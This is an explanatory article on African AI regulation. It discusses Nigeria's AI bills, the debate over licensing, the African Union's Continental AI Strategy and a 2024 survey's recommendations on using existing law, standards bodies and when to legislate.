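The 2023 bill on controlling the use of AI, which Sada Soli introduced in the House of Representatives, would have regulated the lender much earlier. According to TechCabal's *Nigeria’s AI bill proposes mandatory registration and licensing for developers and users*, anyone who builds, imports, sells or uses an AI system in a product would first have to register with a new National Artificial Intelligence Council and get its approval. Someone who only chats with a public AI tool would probably be exempt.

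The bill treats finance as high-risk. The Lagos lender would have to assess the effects of its model, disclose its data sources and design to the council, and accept regular reviews. The trader would have a right to know that AI was involved and to get an explanation or contest the result. She could also complain directly to the council, which would have to investigate and could force the lender to compensate her. The 2023 bill is better for her on complaints than the 2025 one, but leaves the details of the process for later.

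In principle, approval before launch could also catch a biased model before it refuses anyone. But the council would need enough specialists to test the models, and Nigeria's data protection authority reportedly already has funding problems. If the council approved models on paperwork alone, lenders would pay for licences that did little for borrowers. The bill's definition of AI is also wide enough to cover some basic automation software, so the council would have more applications to review. Under the 2025 bill, the lender could launch without a licence, and NITDA could suspend the system later if it posed a serious risk. That means less work for the regulator and honest companies, but some borrowers may be harmed before anyone notices.

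### The dispute over regulating early

Tsado, who founded the advocacy group Alliance4AI, told the news site TechCabal that "Nigeria is about to regulate innovation before enabling it" (*Nigeria’s AI bill puts control first, but at what cost to innovation?*). He fears that local developers will give up or leave, and that Nigerians will end up buying expensive foreign AI that doesn't suit them. Anda Usman, co-founder of the data company Datum Africa, argues that Nigeria made the same mistake with financial technology. Large foreign companies already have lawyers and compliance teams, so licensing could protect them from Nigerian competitors.

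Supporters think public trust requires oversight. John Wambugu, an executive in the creative and digital industries, told TechCabal that a central AI council is "essential for trust, coordination and standard-setting". News Express' *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance* reports that in the Senate's debate on the digital economy bill, Deputy Senate President Barau Jibrin called the bill vital to the economy, and another senator said it would give AI "legality". That last argument is odd, since AI is already legal in Nigeria. Ochube makes a stronger case, pointing out that banks and lenders already use AI for credit scoring and that the state deposit insurer has warned that algorithmic bias is a risk to financial stability.

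The two sides are closer than the quotations suggest. Wambugu also wants lighter licensing for startups. Tsado wants no regulation of academic and pre-commercial projects in Nigeria but strict safety and tax rules for large foreign models. Even his proposal would not exempt a lender that is already refusing people loans, because it is past the pre-commercial stage.

They were also arguing about a bill that may not be the one that passes. The licences and council that TechCabal describes match the 2023 bill, which lawmakers had merged with others almost a year before the article. The digital economy bill has neither, but it does include regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies can test products under relaxed rules, with priority for Nigerian startups. It also provides for grants and tax relief for local technology but does not specify amounts. These measures answer part of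 Tsado's objection, but if the money never comes, developers will still have new duties and little extra help.

NITDA has not always wanted to regulate AI. *Spotlight on AI Development in Nigeria*, an undated note by the law firm DLA Piper Africa, reports the agency's position that doing so was not the government's overriding priority. Other critics told TechCabal that the whole AI programme is premature in a country with such poor infrastructure (*Nigeria’s tech minister Bosun Tijani says AI will transform Nigeria*). Poor infrastructure is a good reason to be sceptical of plans for an AI industry, but that argument does little to help the trader in Lagos, whose lender already has a working model.

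## The African Union's approach and how far to follow foreign models

All 55 countries in the 2024 survey belong to the African Union (AU). Unlike the European Union (EU), the AU cannot pass an AI law that applies directly in its member states. Its treaties bind only the countries that ratify them, and its strategies are not binding. It can still influence national rules by giving governments a text to work from. Tsebee and Oloyede use these documents to trace African cooperation on AI back to 2019.

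| Date | Document | Issued by | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sharm El Sheikh Declaration | AU communications ministers | Calls for a working group on AI |
| 2021 | AI for Africa blueprint | Smart Africa Alliance | Advises governments on AI governance and ethics |
| February 2021 | Resolution 473 | African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights | Calls for a study of AI and human rights, and for a legal and ethical framework |
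| 2022 | Windhoek Statement | Southern African states | Recommends reviewing existing laws and considering legislation for high-risk AI |
| In force 2023 | Malabo Convention | AU | Sets common rules on personal data, cybercrime and electronic transactions |
| February 2024 | Digital Trade Protocol | African Continental Free Trade Area | Requires parties to promote new technologies and govern their ethical and safe use |
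| March 2024 | Draft white paper and roadmap | AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency | Urges governments to follow UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation and prepares for a continental strategy |

Only the convention and the protocol are treaties. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention in 2014, but it took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King’ori consider its influence limited for that reason. The Bennett School (2025) at the University of Cambridge studied 99 AU documents and found mainly broad digital policies and communiqués, with non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination on AI.

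### What the Continental AI Strategy contains

In July 2024 the African Union's Executive Council, which represents all the member states, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The strategy's five focus areas are benefiting from AI, reducing its risks, building capabilities such as electricity, computing power and skills, cooperating across borders, and attracting investment. These lead to fifteen areas of action, starting with governance.

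The governance chapter begins by recommending that governments enforce their existing laws on data protection, consumer protection, competition and intellectual property, and amend them where necessary. Then they should look for gaps. Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. Data protection law would already cover the patients' records, and consumer law might cover false claims about the tool's accuracy. The government would then check whether any regulator can demand proof that the tool works, since the strategy lists the approval of AI medical devices as a possible gap.

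A more ambitious proposal is an independent AI ethics board to review plans for new large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. Public registers would list the AI systems in use in each country, the people they may affect and how to complain. The AU would also draft model legislation for governments to adapt. According to Akana and King’ori, the timetable sets aside 2025 and 2026 for governance bodies, national strategies and fundraising, followed by a review in 2027 and the core projects from 2028.

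Much of this resembles what Tsebee and Oloyede had recommended four months earlier, including giving priority to existing law and using regulatory sandboxes. The resemblance doesn't show that they influenced it, since these ideas were common by then and neither is among the contributors thanked by name in the strategy. Tech Hive Advisory's announcement of the survey's 2025 edition doesn't mention the strategy or list the added recommendations.

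### Strategies as a substitute for law

Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, argue that the AU strategy's main purpose was to give African diplomats a common position in negotiations over the Global Digital Compact, which United Nations members adopted in September 2024. Their best evidence is a speech to the Executive Council in which Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, said that the strategy and a companion text, the African Digital Compact, would serve as "advocacy instruments" in those negotiations. The timing also fits, since the AU had been discussing a common approach since 2019 but did most of the work on the text between April and July 2024.

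The speech is good evidence of why the AU hurried, but weaker evidence that the AU never meant the strategy to guide national policy. A text written only for a September negotiation would not need a timetable to 2030, and Yilma and Wodajo acknowledge that parts of the strategy look like a framework for member states.

Yilma and Wodajo argue more broadly that strategies alone are not enough to govern AI. In the EU, AI strategies from 2018 were the first stage of a process that ended with the AI Act in 2024. Most African governments don't yet have a strategy, and few of those that do have followed it with a law. Strategies have therefore become the continent's main instrument of AI governance, but a strategy can't give a patient the right to challenge a diagnosis or let a regulator fine a hospital. In their view, African policymakers will be "settling for less" than those in other regions unless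 they follow up with stronger measures.

Yilma and Wodajo also worry that the strategy offers too little direction of its own. It suggests considering best practice abroad, citing the EU's AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and a British AI regulation. They point out that Canada had not enacted its bill and Britain had not formally introduced a regulation. They expect African governments to turn to Europe, as governments did while the Malabo Convention was still being ratified.

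### National rules since July 2024

Tsebee and Oloyede wrote that the coming strategy was expected to prompt more national regulation. They define regulation broadly, to include strategies, and by that definition more did follow. The number of national AI plans roughly doubled between 2024 and April 2026, and in November 2026 Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles for AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*).

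Binding law has been much slower. Kenya and Ethiopia have drafted AI bills, and Angola, Egypt, Morocco and Nigeria have bills or plans for them. Kenya's may now stall, because a Senate committee has recommended that the Senate not proceed with its 2026 bill until the country has a national AI policy (Whitehead, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 4 December 2026). South African members of parliament are considering an AI act while officials redraft the withdrawn national policy. Those officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it (Whitehead, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, 2026).

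Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* reports that fully binding law covers only 4.68% of the African indicators in a global index, while nearly 79.5% have no specific regulation. These are shares of indicators, so they don't mean that four-fifths of African countries have no rules on AI.

It is also hard to show that the AU strategy caused the new activity. Nigeria's first AI bill dates from 2021, and Kenya's president had asked for a law before the AU adopted anything. Morocco drafted a bill without a national strategy. The Kenyan and Ethiopian bills follow the EU's approach of banning some uses of AI and setting risk-based requirements for others. The AU may have encouraged governments that were already interested, but most of the legislative ideas seem to have come from elsewhere.

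More non-binding continental documents have followed. In February 2025 the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, published its final roadmap, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa*. In April 2025 almost every AU member signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which endorses an African scientific panel to study AI's risks and its social and economic effects. Yilma and Wodajo see little new in it, because United Nations members had already agreed to create a similar international panel.

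### What the 2024 survey recommends

Tsebee and Oloyede blame part of the problem on African legislators, who leave old laws unamended, often for lack of political will, and prefer rigid rules to general principles. Regulation also tends to neglect competition, energy, the environment and local content (the part that local people and firms play in making a product). The survey gives no example of an overly rigid law, so it is hard to tell how serious that problem is.

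Its ten recommendations are in no stated order of priority, but most of them fit into a sequence:

1. **Use existing law.** Regulators should enforce the laws they have on data, consumers, discrimination and competition. A human rights commission, for instance, could use a constitutional ban on discrimination against a biased algorithm. Where a law falls short, parliament or a sector regulator can amend or supplement it.
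2. **Study before legislating.** Regulators should consult, do research and assess the likely effects of a rule. They should also decide whether they want to regulate the technology itself, its uses or both.
3. **Regulate by sector and by principle.** Rules should suit the risks of each industry and say what a company must achieve, leaving it to choose the method.
4. **Build ways to test AI.** Governments should set up standards bodies and sandboxes, and require red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. They should also try co-regulation, which combines industry standards with formal law.

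The X-ray tool illustrates the choice in the third step. A principle-based rule might require a hospital to ensure that the tool works equally well for all its patients. A detailed rule might require a test on 10,000 images. The principle would still make sense after the technology changed, but an inspector could check the detailed rule far more easily. This is a difficulty for Tsebee and Oloyede, who also say that African regulators are short of skilled staff. Flexible rules can also create more work for advisers such as Tech Hive, though the AU, which has no advisory business, recommends flexibility too.

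Compulsory red teaming fits badly with the third step because it prescribes a method. One solution would be to require it only where failures could be severe, as in medicine, and let other sectors choose their own tests.

### Oloyede on new laws and foreign ones

Oloyede said on "The Data Diva" Talks Privacy Podcast in about late 2025 that he was "not a big fan of making technology a focus of regulation". If a law describes a technology too precisely, it may cause problems its drafters never intended, and parliaments are slow to amend it when the technology changes. A new law often also creates a new authority, which needs money and expertise. He also raised what is usually called the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a technology's effects early on, and the technology is harder to change by the time they know more.

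He would rather use existing law to deal with some of the risks, though he accepted that some situations call for specific rules. He praised Ghana's plan for emerging technologies, in which a central body coordinates existing regulators. For example, the data protection authority would handle personal data and the standards authority product safety. He also praised Côte d'Ivoire's data protection authority for consulting the public before regulating.

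This argument is against certain kinds of AI law, wherever they come from. When Oloyede mentioned that Angola's AI bill borrows from the EU's AI Act, he did not object to the borrowing. His colleague Adaramola describes Angola, Egypt, Kenya and Morocco as having taken a stance similar to the EU's.

Oloyede disputes the common belief that African data protection laws are copies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Africa's first data protection law dates from 2001, long before the GDPR, and South Africa's law has its own terms and concepts. He concedes that an earlier European directive influenced many of the laws and that some countries followed the GDPR. He admires Djibouti's recent law because he thinks its drafters learned from what had failed elsewhere in Africa.

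He is most critical of "adequacy" decisions, the EU's rulings that another country protects personal data well enough for data to move there freely. Oloyede called this an "exclusive club" and said it had more to do with economics and politics than with human rights. Morocco and Mauritius had both sought adequacy decisions without success. He expects more African countries to turn to the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, under which companies can be certified even if their country's law does not resemble Europe's. That scheme also comes from outside Africa, so he can hardly be objecting to rules just because they are foreign. He does not say in this interview that African governments should refuse to copy foreign AI laws, and no other interview is known in which he does.

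### Borrowing a tool or copying a statute

Yilma makes the stronger case against copying in *AI regulation in Africa* (Stuff, 2026), written with Grace Mutung'u, a researcher at Strathmore University in Kenya. They argue that European law assumes mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. The same law may achieve very little where these are missing.

The 2024 survey also calls for rules that suit African needs, and one of its main proposals is a body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurements and technical standards. This foreign model is largely compatible with that goal because Tsebee and Oloyede want the new body to write standards and tests "tailored to African contexts", and tests are easier to adapt than statutes.

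Suppose Ghana wanted to check a speech recognition system for a health hotline. A common method is to play recordings to the system and compare its error rates for different groups of speakers. A Ghanaian standards body could keep that method but use recordings of Twi and Ewe speakers. If the test proved useless, the body could drop it without asking parliament.

A country that copies a foreign statute also adopts the priorities behind it. The EU's list of high-risk uses, for example, includes credit scoring but not advice to farmers, which could matter more in a country where most people depend on farming. The AI Act also relies on standards organisations and independent assessors. A country that copied the Act's duties without having such bodies would impose requirements on companies that nobody could check.

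Tools can bring foreign assumptions too, for instance if a benchmark contains only American voices. Tools also become much harder to drop once a law requires them. A body on the scale of NIST would be expensive. Tsebee and Oloyede suggest it could be continental, which would spread the cost, but the AU would then have to coordinate better on AI than it has so far.

Kiito Shilongo, a technology policy fellow at Mozilla, thinks "copying" is the wrong description. She told Techpoint Africa's *Africa's AI policy* that people from foreign development agencies take part in African policymaking and bring their countries' ideas and interests with them. The article suggests copying how the EU makes policy instead. Shilongo says EU consultations can last six months, while African ones may last only one. She and her colleagues had tried several times to work with the AU and got no acknowledgement, although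 the AU's own strategy calls for open public consultation.

### When to regulate

Tsebee and Oloyede describe three positions on when to regulate AI. Some people want AI laws immediately, others want to build infrastructure first, and others think existing laws cover many of the risks. Tsebee and Oloyede see growing agreement that some form of regulation is necessary, and their recommendations are closest to the third position.

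The case for legislating now is that companies and governments are already using AI. In the opinion piece that allAfrica republished from Premium Times, Ochube points to medical imaging and farming as well as lending. Yilma and Mutung'u agree that Africa needs AI legislation, which could protect people's rights and create regulators to enforce them. But they want governments to study local uses and harms before legislating, and to consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare until better rules exist. Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI in screening for tuberculosis and cervical cancer, and where specialists are scarce, a moratorium might leave some patients with no screening. Morocco's moratorium was easier to justify because it covered only facial recognition.

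People who would build infrastructure first argue that, without reliable electricity, data and skills, there will be little African AI to regulate, and that early rules will burden the few local companies. Whitehead (2026), in *Vodacom and Bowmans Call for African-Shaped, Phased Approach to AI Regulation*, reports a milder proposal from the telecoms company Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans, who want regulation introduced in phases that suit African conditions. Vodacom has an obvious interest in how strict the early phases are. The weakness of waiting is that foreign AI products reach African users through their phones, even in countries without a data centre.

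Relying on existing law is the quickest option, since a regulator can act without waiting for parliament. It works badly in countries with no data protection authority, and for harms that involve no personal data. Yilma and Mutung'u warn that many African technology laws go unenforced. They give this as a reason to be cautious about new AI laws, but it applies equally to relying on existing laws.

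The best choice therefore depends on what is stopping a regulator from acting. If a health regulator has no power to demand evidence that an X-ray tool works, parliament needs to change the law. If it has that power but no staff who can evaluate the evidence, hiring two or three specialists would probably help patients more than passing an AI act.
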